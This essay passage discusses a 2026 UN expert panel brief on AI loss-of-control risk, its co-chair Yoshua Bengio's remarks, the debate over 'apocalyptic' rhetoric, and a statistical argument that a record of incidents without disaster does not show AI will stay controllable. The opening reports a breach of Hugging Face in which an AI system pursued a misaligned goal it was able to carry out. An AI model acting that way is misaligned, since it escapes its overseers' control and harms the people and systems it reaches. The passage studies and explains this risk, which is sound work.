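In September 2026, an independent scientific panel of 40 experts set up by the United Nations published a brief on the breach of Hugging Face. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control or estimate the probability of anything worse than the breach. It also doesn't treat the uncertainty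 as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

Some panel members were also unhappy with how people talk about the risk. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had warned earlier that month that people who build AI think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, panel member Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her company sells AI, so she has an interest in keeping people calm, but Bengio, who has long warned about AI risk, made a similar point. He wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", which experts still disagree about.

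The panel is right not to find the uncertainty reassuring. Suppose 4,000 incidents with AI agents pass without a single one costing $1.4 billion. If the incidents are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 4,000, by a standard statistical rule. If millions of human-level copies caused 100,000 incidents a year, that rate would mean about 75 such disasters every year. The same record is just as compatible with none, and it comes from weaker systems, which may be a poor guide to stronger ones.
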